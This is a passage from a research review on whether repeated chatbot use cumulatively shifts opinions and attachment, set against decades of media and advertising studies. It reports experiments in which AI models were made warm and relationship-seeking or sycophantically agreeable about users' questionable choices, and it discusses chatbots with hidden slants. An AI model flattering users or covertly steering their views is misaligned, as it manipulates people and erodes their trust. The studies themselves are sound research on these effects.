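Liking a chatbot does not necessarily mean being persuaded by it. A user might grow fond of it and ignore its politics, or find it dull and still trust what it says about tax. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on single conversations, measured persuasion as a shift in people's confidence in experts. Participants who trusted the AI's competence more were easier to persuade, but those with more emotional trust in it were harder to persuade. These are correlations, because the experiment did not assign people their levels of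 trust. Still, they are a reason for caution, because most research on repeated use measures how people feel about a chatbot and very little of it measures persuasion.

### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

The largest experiment on repeated use comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied the model's behaviour from formal and impersonal to warm and relationship-seeking, which included joking, claiming feelings and experiences of its own, and showing an interest in the user.

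Kirk and colleagues controlled how relationship-seeking the model was by intervening inside it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers on the way to producing a reply. The researchers trained a pattern of numbers that makes replies more relationship-seeking, then added or subtracted a set amount of it while the model ran. They used five settings, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. This steering is harder for users to undo than written instructions. When simulated users asked for a change of manner, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The median model released in 2025 scores about 0.28 on the same −1 to +1 scale, so it is already somewhat warm.

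The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Average lead of warm models | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points | Lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (no detectable difference) | No clear change in the lead |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | Fell by 1.7 a week overall, faster with warm models |
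| Sadness that the week's chats were over | 6.0 | Rose by 1.9 a week overall, faster with warm models |
| Seeing it as more friend than tool | 14.5 | Stable after the first week |

The warm models' lead over the cold models shrank as ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19. People tiring of the warm models therefore explains only about half of the change. Companies that tune a chatbot to users' first impressions will overestimate how much users will enjoy a warm manner a month later. Too much warmth also put people off from the start. Engagement and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5 and were lower at the warmest setting.

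Attachment, however, increased. People grew sadder at the end of each week's conversations even as they felt less understood. But most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot, so it may have been a reaction to the ending more than a steady build-up. Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23% were coming to like the model less while missing it more. They would expect one extra person in this category for every 23 people assigned to a warm model instead of a cold one. They used only the direction of the trends, so even a slight drift could put someone in the category.

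The measure closest to influence is reliance, which combined acting on the model's advice or information with wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Participants were randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and those who discussed personal matters relied on the model more. The gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, even as their ratings of the model's helpfulness fell relative to the policy group's. So reliance can grow while satisfaction declines, at least on personal matters.

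### One conversation against a month of them

Kirk and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 1,506 people had a single session with the study's AI and no further contact with it until a follow-up survey about a month later. Together, the two experiments seem to show a change that appears after repeated use but not after one session, which is what proponents of the cumulative-influence reading have asked for.

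Compared with a month of using cold models, a month of using warm ones raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by 5.8 points and their belief that AI systems are conscious by 4.9 points. After a single session, the differences were 1.3 and 0.9 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

Each of these four estimates compares randomly assigned groups. Comparisons between the experiments are less secure because the researchers did not randomly decide who joined which one. A bigger problem is that they questioned the month-long group on the day of its last conversation and the other group about a month after its only one, so any effect of the single session had weeks to fade. If one conversation raised belief in AI consciousness by two points, and 82% of the shift lasted from each week to the next, as in the social-media pilot, 0.9 points would be left after four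 weeks, which is what the researchers measured. The results are compatible with accumulation, but also with recent conversations counting for more than old ones. A group that had its only conversation on the last day of the month would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

A behavioural test at the end of each experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them leave or stay to say goodbye to the AI. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took their own time. After a month, 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice those after a single session, which implies that around 28% of the single-session group stayed. Ordinary politeness must account for much of both figures, and people who have talked to something for a month may feel that leaving without a word is ruder.

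Gausen described these findings as "self reinforcement loops of attachment and separation distress", but Kirk and colleagues say only that such cycles may arise. In such a loop, wanting the chatbot more would lead people to use it more, which would make them want it even more. The study fixed conversations at five a week, so nobody's use could grow in response to attachment. People who were sadder at parting expected to seek more AI companionship later, though this correlation could also reflect how lonely they were to begin with.

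The companionship result still matters to the dispute because, if a month with a warm model makes people want more of the same, it has changed their preferences, even if their views on tax stay the same. Wanting AI company is already fairly common. Before the experiment, 33% of the month-long group said they had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day.

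### Whom people ask for advice

A change in whom people turn to would affect how many other people they hear from. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested this with 1,364 US adults over three weeks. Three groups had twelve conversations each with a version of GPT-4o, which agreed with one group, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. A fourth group had no conversations. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement might do some harm.

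Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They preferred to ask other people, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the agreeable AI than with the neutral one (d = 0.19, about a fifth of a standard deviation). With the agreeable AI, the teacher would thus be a little more likely to take a quarrel to the chatbot instead of a friend.

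This difference was already there in the first week and stayed about the same through further weeks of agreement. It may have built up over the four conversations before the first rating, but a weekly measure can't detect that.

The only measure from individual sessions that kept growing was how understood people felt. It rose with both the agreeable and the neutral AI, more steeply with the agreeable one, even though the researchers wiped the model's memory after every conversation. Kirk and colleagues, however, found that people felt less understood as the weeks passed. The two studies used different models and questions, and Kirk's participants talked every weekday instead of every other day, so no single difference obviously explains the conflicting results. Together, the studies don't support treating growing closeness as a general rule of chatbot use.

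Mood after the conversations and certainty in one's own view stayed flat or declined slightly, and the agreeable AI left people no more certain than the neutral one. It also didn't make them less intellectually humble or more inclined to rate themselves above the average person. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one conversation with an agreeable AI left people with more extreme political views, or less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. If such effects compounded, three weeks of agreement might have affected humility or certainty. The researchers detected no such effect, although they didn't measure political views.

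People with the agreeable AI became less satisfied with their social lives. They rated their interactions with others at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. But they spent just as much time with other people, so the chatbot had not yet displaced that contact. The study provides evidence that people changed how they regard their friends as advisers, but supports only a much more limited claim about their habits.

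Outside an experiment, people also choose which kind of chatbot they talk to. When the researchers let 500 people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best. This preference would keep people talking to an agreeable chatbot long after a three-week study ends.

### What a chatbot's memory adds

In single conversations, tailoring an argument to the listener added less than half a point to its effect. This may be because the models had no earlier conversations with the listener to draw on. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, gave models several days to learn about the people they were talking to.

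The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the chatbot had no record of earlier sessions. In another, it received a running summary of them. In a third, it had a personal profile of the participant from the start, drawn from a questionnaire that took a median of 26 minutes to fill in.

Closeness to the chatbot rose in all three groups, by about 0.15 points a session, and ratings of its competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14 each. As the days went on, participants also reported deeper conversations and greater willingness to take its advice. Neither kind of personalisation had a detectable effect on closeness or on how fast it grew, although participants rated both personalised versions as much more tailored to them than the ordinary one.

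In a four-week study by Kirk and colleagues, people whose model had access to past conversations scored it 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember them, compared with 33 for the model without a memory. Yet memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it. It slightly raised ratings of the model as a friend (by three points) and of AI as conscious (by 4.5 points). Kirk and colleagues suggest that warmth can substitute for real knowledge of the user. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm one rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one.

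Personalisation at first reduced people's stated willingness to take advice, by 0.34 points with the memory version and 0.39 with the profile version. The researchers suggest that people find a chatbot intrusive when it has too much information about them too soon, which could be true of the profile version. In the first session, though, the memory version had nothing to remember, only an instruction to tailor its replies, so the wording of that instruction is a more likely cause. The profile group's gap then narrowed by about 0.05 points a session, which would still leave it roughly 0.2 points behind on the fifth day.

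Two results suggest that memory increases the AI's influence. People mentioned more personal facts, feelings and opinions as the sessions went on, with an increase of about 0.25 items a session for the memory version and 0.16 for the ordinary one. In a final task, where participants looked for unusual uses of a household object, those with the memory version accepted about half a plausible suggestion more from the AI. They did not accept more impossible suggestions, which suggests openness to reasonable ideas more than blind trust. Both results come from exploratory analyses that were not corrected for the number of tests, and the final task took place only once, so it can't show whether the AI's influence grew over time.

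The evidence that personalisation did little is stronger than the evidence that repeated use did a lot, because only the evidence on personalisation comes from random assignment. Ratings rose over time in all three groups, but everyone in the study used a chatbot every day, so we can't tell how much ratings would have changed if people had only answered the same questions five days in a row. The analysis also leaves out people who didn't finish, and anyone who disliked the chatbot had more reason to drop out. Repeated use probably did matter more than personalisation, though, since it is hard to see why answering questions alone would make a chatbot seem more competent.

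Familiarity doesn't always lead to longer conversations, either. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a two-week trial of a companion chatbot. People opened the chatbot about as often at the end as at the beginning, but their opening accounts of what was on their minds shrank by 3.4% a day, or about a third over the two weeks. Their ratings of its helpfulness rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. They seem to have learned how much they needed to tell it. If the teacher did the same over a year, her chatbot would have fewer words to work with in each conversation, though it could still draw on stored text from earlier ones.

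### A month of debate without a control group

Unlike these studies, *Talk2AI* appears to report whether people's opinions on public issues changed week by week. Its 770 Italian participants each debated one topic (climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation) with the same model in four weekly sessions. After each session they rated, out of 100, how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

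*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) found that conviction was stable, and people who began highly convinced rarely drifted to low conviction. Self-reported opinion change varied much more, and many people rated theirs in the upper-middle part of the scale. Participants who trusted language models more also reported more change.

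The study can't show what caused these results because it had no control group of people who had a neutral chat, or no chat, for four weeks. Every participant debated with an AI, and random assignment decided only which of four models and which topic they got. That allows a comparison between, say, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, but not an estimate of the effect of four weeks of debate. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four sessions, and 770 passed the quality checks.

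The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in the user's arguments and to keep to the topic, but not to argue for a particular side. The chat page also suggested ways for users to challenge the model. Users' stable conviction under these conditions is weak evidence of what would happen if a chatbot pushed the same policy every week.

The question about conviction is also ambiguous. Participants began each session by writing at least 50 words, so by the third week "your initial arguments" could mean the ones they had written that day. Someone whose position had changed a lot since the first week could still report being fully convinced in every session.

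Carrillo and colleagues conclude that models persuade only people with particular psychological traits, but without a control group their study can't show that anyone was persuaded, or that anyone wasn't. Trusting people may be easier to influence, but they may also be readier to say that a conversation changed their minds. Carrillo and colleagues also interpret reported change as a feeling of having been influenced, which is easier to defend. Someone could report a change of 50 out of 100 after each of four conversations and still hold almost the view she started with, so adding up these reports would greatly exaggerate the cumulative effect.

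### Are familiar users easier to persuade?

To find out whether the teacher has become easier to persuade, researchers would have to give the same argument to people randomly assigned to weeks of use or to none. None of these studies reports such a test. Kirk and colleagues collected data that would allow a similar comparison. Half of their participants spent the month discussing UK policy issues with a model that argued in favour, and rated their support before and after each conversation. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas every week, and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers held these results back for a separate paper. The results could show whether a conversation in the fourth week persuades people more than one in the first, although participants chose their issues from a menu and may have picked different sorts later on.

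The best indirect evidence so far comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. By the final survey, participants had been using the researchers' service for about three months. One openly persuasive conversation then moved them by 0.36 SD, whereas the same two models had moved people on Prolific, who had no history with the service, by 0.56 and 0.82 SD. If familiarity made people much easier to persuade, we would expect a larger shift among the long-term users. But the voters in the long experiment differed from the Prolific sample in many ways, and the persuasive conversation took place inside the survey, not with the assistant they had got used to. The comparison is evidence against a very large effect of familiarity, but a modest effect remains possible.

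The evidence on moral preferences is even more limited. Lyu and colleagues and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* both report shifts in moral judgement, but participants had only one round of persuasive conversations. Nobody has tested whether a second round adds to the effect of the first.

Proponents of the minimal-effects reading can fairly say that there is no evidence of compounding change in political or moral preferences. They can add that the appeal of a warm chatbot fades, that memory has had much less effect than many people expected, and that the shift in whom people ask for advice levelled off early. But most of these findings concern feelings about chatbots, and a study that doesn't report political opinions isn't evidence that they stayed the same.

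Proponents of the cumulative-influence reading can point to growing attachment, a stronger wish for AI company after a month, and people seeing a chatbot as closer to the equal of a friend. They can also explain how such changes would matter even if no conversation became more persuasive. In the worked example of weekly arguments, a fairly strong reply each week cut one chatbot's long-run influence from 0.94 to 0.24 SD. If the teacher stopped discussing such things with other people, the chatbot's long-run effect could quadruple while b stayed the same. That requires her to talk to other people less, but after three weeks with an agreeable AI, participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study were spending as much time with other people as the neutral group was.

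## What long exposure to news and television did to opinions

The longest chatbot experiment so far lasted about three months. Researchers have studied daily exposure to newspapers, radio and television for more than eighty years, and they have had the same argument. Some thought the media hardly changed anyone's mind, while others thought the methods covered too short a period to detect the changes.

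### Where "minimal effects" came from

The idea that mass media have minimal effects goes back to a study of the 1940 US presidential election. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet had interviewers question about 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to November. Their book, *The People's Choice* (1944), reported that few voters changed sides. Klapper (1957), whose review *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* became the basis of an influential 1960 book, counts about ten voters who kept their opinion for every one who converted. A 1948 study of Elmira, New York, found a ratio of nine to one.

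Klapper calls keeping one's opinion "reinforcement", but the interviews couldn't show that the campaign caused it, because every voter lived through the campaign. Some loyal voters might have drifted away without months of friendly newspaper stories, and others would have stayed loyal anyway. Both parties were also campaigning, so if they were about equally persuasive, few people would have changed sides even if either campaign would have been powerful on its own.

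Klapper's claim about persuasion covers short campaigns and sets aside "long-range phenomena, such as the building of religious values". Klapper did not conclude that the media have little effect of any kind. He attributes the lack of conversions to protective influences: people choose media they agree with, remember what suits them, and belong to groups that share their opinions. Where these influences are absent, the media can change minds directly, and Klapper considers the media quite effective on new issues. He even warns researchers against "blindly minimizing" the effects of media that address huge audiences every day with one voice.

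One of Klapper's examples concerns musical taste rather than voting. Among some 700 regular listeners to classical music on the radio, 53% owed their interest to radio or had developed a mild interest through it. Almost all of them also had another motive, such as a friend or fiancé who urged them to listen, so radio was not the only cause. But their preferences had changed, and a poll about policy would not have detected it.

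One of these protective influences may not apply to chatbots. A conservative who buys a conservative newspaper has chosen its politics, but the schoolteacher chose her chatbot for help with lesson plans. Her politics would not have stopped her from using it if its answers leaned against her view of the fuel tax.

### Why laboratories found more than surveys

By the 1950s, psychologists were changing attitudes quite easily in experiments, while researchers who surveyed real audiences kept finding little change. The Yale psychologist Carl Hovland compared the two sets of results in a 1959 article. In many experiments, a third to a half of the audience or more changed their opinions, whereas the Erie County researchers estimated that the campaign had changed the positions of about 5% of voters. Hovland argued that these results did not conflict, because the experiments and surveys dealt with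 different situations.

Most of Hovland's reasons apply to chatbots. Everyone in an experiment receives the message, but outside experiments the audience is largely people who already agree. Paid chatbot sessions differ from unsolicited campaign texts in the same way. Experimenters usually measure opinions immediately, while surveys measure them later, after people have talked to friends and family. Experimenters also tend to pick issues on which opinions can move, while surveys cover the issues people care about most. This is consistent with the gap between the ten-point shifts on ordinary policies and the two- or three-point shifts on Harris and Trump.

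Hovland also suspected that people found a message more credible when they heard it in a classroom or a university study. This is less clearly a reason to discount the chatbot results. Participants may well trust a chatbot more because researchers provided it, but people who have used an assistant for a year have their own reasons to trust it.

Another difference should have made the survey effects larger. Experiments usually tested a single message, while surveys covered a whole campaign with all its repetition. If repetition added a great deal, voters' opinions should have changed more than those of laboratory audiences, but they changed less. This is fair evidence for the minimal-effects reading when two sides compete over a choice that people have already half made, but we can learn little from it about years of exposure to one source. *Communication, Mass*, an encyclopedia article, attributes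 part of the impression of limited effects to researchers' habit of studying specific messages over short periods.

### Heavy viewers and light viewers

George Gerbner and Larry Gross, communication researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, set out their cultivation theory in a 1976 article. It holds that television tells so many similar stories that people who watch a lot of it over years come to see the real world as more like the television one. Violent crime is far more common in television drama than in life. When Gerbner and Gross asked people questions such as how likely they were to encounter violence, heavy viewers were more likely than light viewers to give the answer that matched television.

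No single programme would have this effect, so a single-exposure experiment could not test the theory. The theory is probably the closest thing in media research to the cumulative-influence reading.

But the differences are small. In 1997 Michael Morgan and James Shanahan pooled two decades of cultivation studies and found an average correlation of about 0.09 between watching television and giving answers that match how television portrays the world. If half the sample watched a lot and half watched little, the two halves' average answers would differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. One overt conversation about basic income moved people twice as far, though most of that kind of effect fades.

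Gerbner and colleagues replied that the comparison understates television's influence, because light viewers also watch a good deal and live among heavy viewers. They may be right, but their reply is also a problem for the theory, because if television has affected everybody, comparing viewers with one another can't measure how much.

A more serious problem is that heavy viewers already differ from light viewers in other ways. People who are ill, out of work or afraid to go out in the evening have more reason to stay in and watch television. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald found in 1979 that heavy viewers in Toronto were more afraid of crime but also tended to live in neighbourhoods with more of it. Once the researchers took local crime into account, the overall relationship between viewing and fear disappeared. Paul Hirsch then reanalysed the American data and found that people who watched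 no television were more fearful than light viewers, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

A survey comparing heavy and light users of AI would have the same problem. If people who talk to a chatbot for three hours a day are lonelier or more suspicious than others, the chatbot may have made them so, or lonely and suspicious people may talk to chatbots more. Fifty years of cultivation research have not settled that question for television, so I would put little weight on such correlations in either direction.

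### A partisan channel reaches some towns first

The conservative channel Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable systems in about 20% of US towns carried it. Which towns got it early seems to have been largely accidental, after accounting for differences such as population and the size of the cable system. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan compared voting in 9,256 towns. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it.

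This figure, like the effect of assignment in the stealth experiment, averages over everybody, including the many people who never watched, so the effect on viewers must have been larger. In a 2006 draft, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the channel had persuaded 3–8% of its viewers to vote Republican. They widened the range to 3–28% in the published version because the estimate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer.

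Half a point is small, but some of these votes were cast in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes. A shift of 0.4 points from one party to the other among 70,000 voters would have covered that margin. The estimate is therefore an example of the small but decisive influence that is hard to rule out on the minimal-effects reading.

In a 2017 article, Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used a different natural experiment, the numbering of cable channels. People watch a channel slightly more when it has a low number, and cable companies assigned the numbers for reasons that had little to do with local politics. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that watching an average of 2.5 extra minutes of Fox News a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among viewers who watched more because of the channel's position.

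They also built a model of how the channel's influence changed over time. Without Fox News on cable, they estimated, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008. Fox's audience grew over those years and its coverage moved further to the right, so the increase can't be attributed solely to influence accumulating in individual viewers. The model also assumes that viewers' ideologies evolve with what they watch. It shows how large the effect could become if that assumption is right, but the estimates don't come from observing the same viewers change year by year.

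Fox News stayed on the air in these towns, so neither study can show what happens when people stop watching. DellaVigna and Kaplan suggest that voters may be misled at first and then learn to allow for the channel's bias, which would make the effect temporary even if they keep watching. They also consider that voters may never fully allow for it, which would make the effect permanent. The same uncertainty applies to a chatbot with a consistent slant.

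### What happened when the exposure stopped

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran an experiment in which the exposure stopped. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN, its more liberal competitor. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that the 763 participants had been watching an average of 14 hours of Fox a week. For four weeks in September 2020, the researchers paid a random 40% of them $15 an hour to watch CNN. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours a week, or a little over 20 hours in all. They also had to pass quizzes about the programmes, and Broockman and Kalla told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they averaged 12.4 correct answers out of 15.

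Three days after the payments ended, the two groups differed on many of the subjects CNN had covered. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the CNN viewers were seven points more likely to support voting by mail and six points less likely to believe that Joe Biden wanted to end police funding. Their ratings of Donald Trump fell by three points on a 0 to 100 scale. Their attitudes to policing, race and climate change hardly moved. The researchers detected no effect on how the viewers voted, but a study of 763 people was too small to detect the half-point shift that DellaVigna and Kaplan found. PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* explains that the published article presents the results as evidence against the theory that hearing the other side only hardens people's views.

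Twenty hours of television thus moved opinions of Trump about as far as six minutes with a chatbot did in the experiments before the 2024 election. The comparison is rough, since the effect of television was measured days later and the effect of the chatbot within minutes, but hours of exposure are evidently a poor guide to persuasion. The television study also compares a month of CNN with none, so it can't show whether the fourth week added anything to the effect of the first.

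Two months later, most of the participants had gone back to Fox and most of the changes had faded, although Kalla called the later data inconclusive. People forget what they stop watching. If 82% of an effect lasts from one week to the next, as in the social-media pilot, forgetting alone would shrink a six-point difference to about one point in two months. But these viewers were also watching Fox again for hours every week. Broockman and Kalla write that a favourite channel's coverage "replenishes" its viewers' beliefs, so an effect that would otherwise fade can hold steady while people keep watching.

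In an experiment in China, by contrast, students kept up their new reading habits. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting around internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. The researchers then temporarily encouraged some students to read the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and those students went on reading uncensored news after the encouragement ended.

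These students' knowledge, beliefs and plans changed, and the changes lasted. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, a brief from a Stanford research centre on the Chinese economy, reports that students who were newly exposed to the uncensored internet were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong. They were also 64% more likely to consider studying abroad, which is a preference about their own lives, and became more pessimistic about China's economy and government.

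This experiment offers some support for both readings of the AI evidence. Students given access to a new source ignored it for months, which supports the minimal-effects argument about scarce attention. But a modest push created lasting demand for the source, which fits the cumulative-influence reading. Chen and Yang's results suggest that people's reading habits can change more durably than any one opinion they form from what they read.

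### Switching an algorithm on and off

Much the same thing seems to have happened on X, formerly Twitter. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment with 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023. X's default algorithmic feed selected and ranked posts, including some from accounts the user didn't follow, while its chronological feed showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the feeds and paid them to use it for seven weeks.

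Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of political attitudes by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). These users also became 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching it off moved the same index by 0.02 SD, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change detectably in either group.

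Switching the algorithm off did not undo its effect, and Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people had changed whom they followed. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations, and people who got it began following more conservative activists, whose posts they would have kept seeing after turning it off. The researchers found that the share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds would now be nine percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched, an increase of 60%.

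This could also explain why an earlier study, conducted during the 2020 US election, detected no effect on political attitudes when researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. The result was reasonable evidence that removing an algorithm for a while does little to change attitudes, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm had never affected them.

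But the asymmetry may come from differences between the groups rather than a lasting effect of the algorithm. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to choose themselves, and they were slightly older and better educated than the rest. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not match people on traits they hadn't measured, such as a wish for control, that might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. Nobody switched the algorithm on at random and then off again at random, which would have tested its lasting influence directly.

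The effect was also concentrated among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. This fits Klapper's argument that media mostly reinforce existing leanings. But average opinion still shifts even if an algorithm influences only people already inclined toward the views it promotes.

In these experiments, changes in opinion lasted about as long as people kept seeing the new material. The CNN viewers went back to Fox and their new views faded, the Chinese students kept reading and theirs persisted, and X users kept following the accounts they had added. The three studies are quite different, so the comparison is suggestive at best. It is still relevant to follow-ups of single AI conversations, which measure how much of the effect remains after people stop hearing the argument. Regular users whose chatbot keeps making the argument are more like regular Fox viewers.

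### How a chatbot differs from a channel

| Source | Who chooses the topic | How one-sided it is | Length of exposure | Rival sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News in new towns | Editors | Consistently conservative | Up to four years | Available |
| CNN for Fox viewers | Editors | Critical of Trump | Four weeks | Less Fox during the study, then a return to it |
| Uncensored internet in China | The reader, with some encouragement | A contrast with censored news | Up to 18 months | Censored media remained |
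| X's algorithmic feed | The algorithm and the user's own follows | Both sides, with extra conservative posts | Seven weeks | Available, but fewer posts from news outlets |
| Everyday chatbot | Mostly the user | Depends on the provider | Open-ended | Available |

The choice of topic is probably the most important difference. Broockman and Kalla trace much of the effect in their study to "partisan coverage filtering", in which each channel reports the facts that help its side and leaves out the others. CNN viewers came to consider Covid more important and Fox's favourite issues less important. X's algorithm also changed people's priorities. A chatbot that waits for questions can't decide for the teacher that immigration is the week's most important story. It could still leave inconvenient facts out of its answer about the fuel tax, and she would be unlikely to notice. If she asked it for a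 news summary every morning, it would be choosing topics much as an editor does.

The amount of political material differs just as much. About half the posts in X users' feeds were political, while the assistant in the stealth experiment seldom mentioned basic income. Although the stealth experiment lasted a week longer, its effect on opinion was less than a third of the effect of switching on X's algorithm. The two studies measured different opinions, but we would expect a difference in this direction if the amount of political material matters.

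People know roughly where Fox and CNN stand, but a chatbot's position is harder to identify. A month of watching CNN made Fox viewers more aware of Fox's omissions (by 0.20 SD on one question), even though they distrusted CNN and didn't come to like it any better. A chatbot that people regard as neutral might meet less resistance, so a hidden slant could have more effect per word than a channel's open one. Most of the time, though, a chatbot will have no consistent side to argue, and the media results apply only to the extent that it has one.

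The media evidence is most useful to proponents of the cumulative-influence reading because it covers long exposure. Four years of Fox News is far longer than any chatbot experiment, and a habit of using AI could easily last as long. The habit could also have effects that outlast it, as X's algorithm did. If the teacher's chatbot recommended a newsletter about taxes and she subscribed, the newsletter would keep arriving after she stopped using the chatbot.

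Rival sources protect people only if they use them. A second study by Broockman and Kalla, summarised by PoliSciData, found that about one American in seven watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and that relatively few of the viewers who share a channel's politics also watch the other side. Chinese students had access to uncensored news but didn't use it. The teacher is better protected than either group, as long as she keeps talking to colleagues who disagree with her and reading things the chatbot didn't pick.

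## What long advertising experiments found

Advertisers have run experiments that are both randomised and long. The Fox News evidence covers years of exposure, but towns did not get the channel at random, and the randomised CNN experiment lasted only a month. An advertiser can show extra commercials to randomly chosen households for a year and then compare their purchases with those of other households. Such experiments are a useful precedent for a chatbot that favours one side day after day, because people see advertisements repeatedly, sometimes for months or years, and researchers can measure the effect on purchases or votes as well as opinions.

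These experiments are a limited guide to AI persuasion. A commercial can't answer a viewer's objections, and few people choose to watch one, so the experiments are more informative about an AI's passing remarks than about its long arguments. Most of them also compare more advertising with less, for products that people have known for decades.

### Different commercials for neighbouring households

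In the 1980s, a research system called BehaviorScan let companies send different commercials to different households in the same American town and track what each household bought. Lodish and colleagues (1995) analysed 389 of these "split-cable" tests in *How TV-Advertising Works*. About half of the tests of heavier advertising showed no statistically significant effect on sales, according to the textbook *Case Studies in Advertising*. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that the advertising that worked raised sales by 18% on average, typically within six months.

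A companion article, *A Summary of Fifty-Five In-Market Experimental Estimates of the Long-Term Effect*, covers 55 tests of established products, each followed for three years. In each test, one group of households saw heavier advertising than another for the first year. The extra advertising then stopped, and the researchers tracked both groups for two more years, when the groups differed only in the advertising they had seen in the first year.

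When a year of heavier advertising significantly raised sales, the gain over the two years after the extra advertising stopped was about as large as the first year's gain, mainly because people bought the product at a higher rate. Measuring only the first year would have missed about half of the three-year gain.

This is good evidence that repeated exposure can have consequences long after it ends, as the cumulative-influence reading predicts. But someone who tries a yoghurt because of a commercial and likes it has a new reason to buy it again, even after forgetting the commercial. The schoolteacher can't try out a fuel tax that way. The result therefore applies better to a chatbot that gets her to take up a new habit than to one that changes her opinion of a policy.

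### No effect in the first year, none later

Where heavier advertising had no significant effect in the first year, it had none on average in the next two. Proponents of the minimal-effects reading could conclude from this that, in general, influence that doesn't appear early won't appear later. If so, the lack of a clear upward trend during the eight weeks of stealth persuasion would be strong evidence against any later rise.

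The extra advertising in these tests ended after a year, so the follow-up could detect only a delayed effect of the old commercials. It couldn't show whether a second year of heavier advertising would have worked where the first had failed, which matters because the cumulative-influence reading is mostly about continued exposure.

A year of commercials is also a much longer trial than eight weeks, and during those eight weeks more than half of the stealth group never received an argument for the assigned side. If a chatbot argued for the same policy every week for a year without changing opinion, the split-cable tests would be a fair reason to expect no change afterwards.

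Some of the failed campaigns may also have worked a little. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) point out in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* that BehaviorScan covered only about 3,000 households in total, so each test probably had a poor chance of detecting a small effect. Sorting the tests by statistical significance could then place a campaign with a small real effect among the failures. It could also place a useless campaign among the successes if the households that saw more of it happened to contain keener buyers, who would probably go on buying more for years. The doubling and the absence of late effects are therefore both rough averages.

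### Twenty-one months of Pandora

The clearest case of a short experiment understating a long-run response comes from Pandora, an American music-streaming service whose free version plays commercials between songs. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment with almost 35 million listeners that ran from June 2014 to April 2016. Huang, Reiley and Riabov released the first version in 2018.

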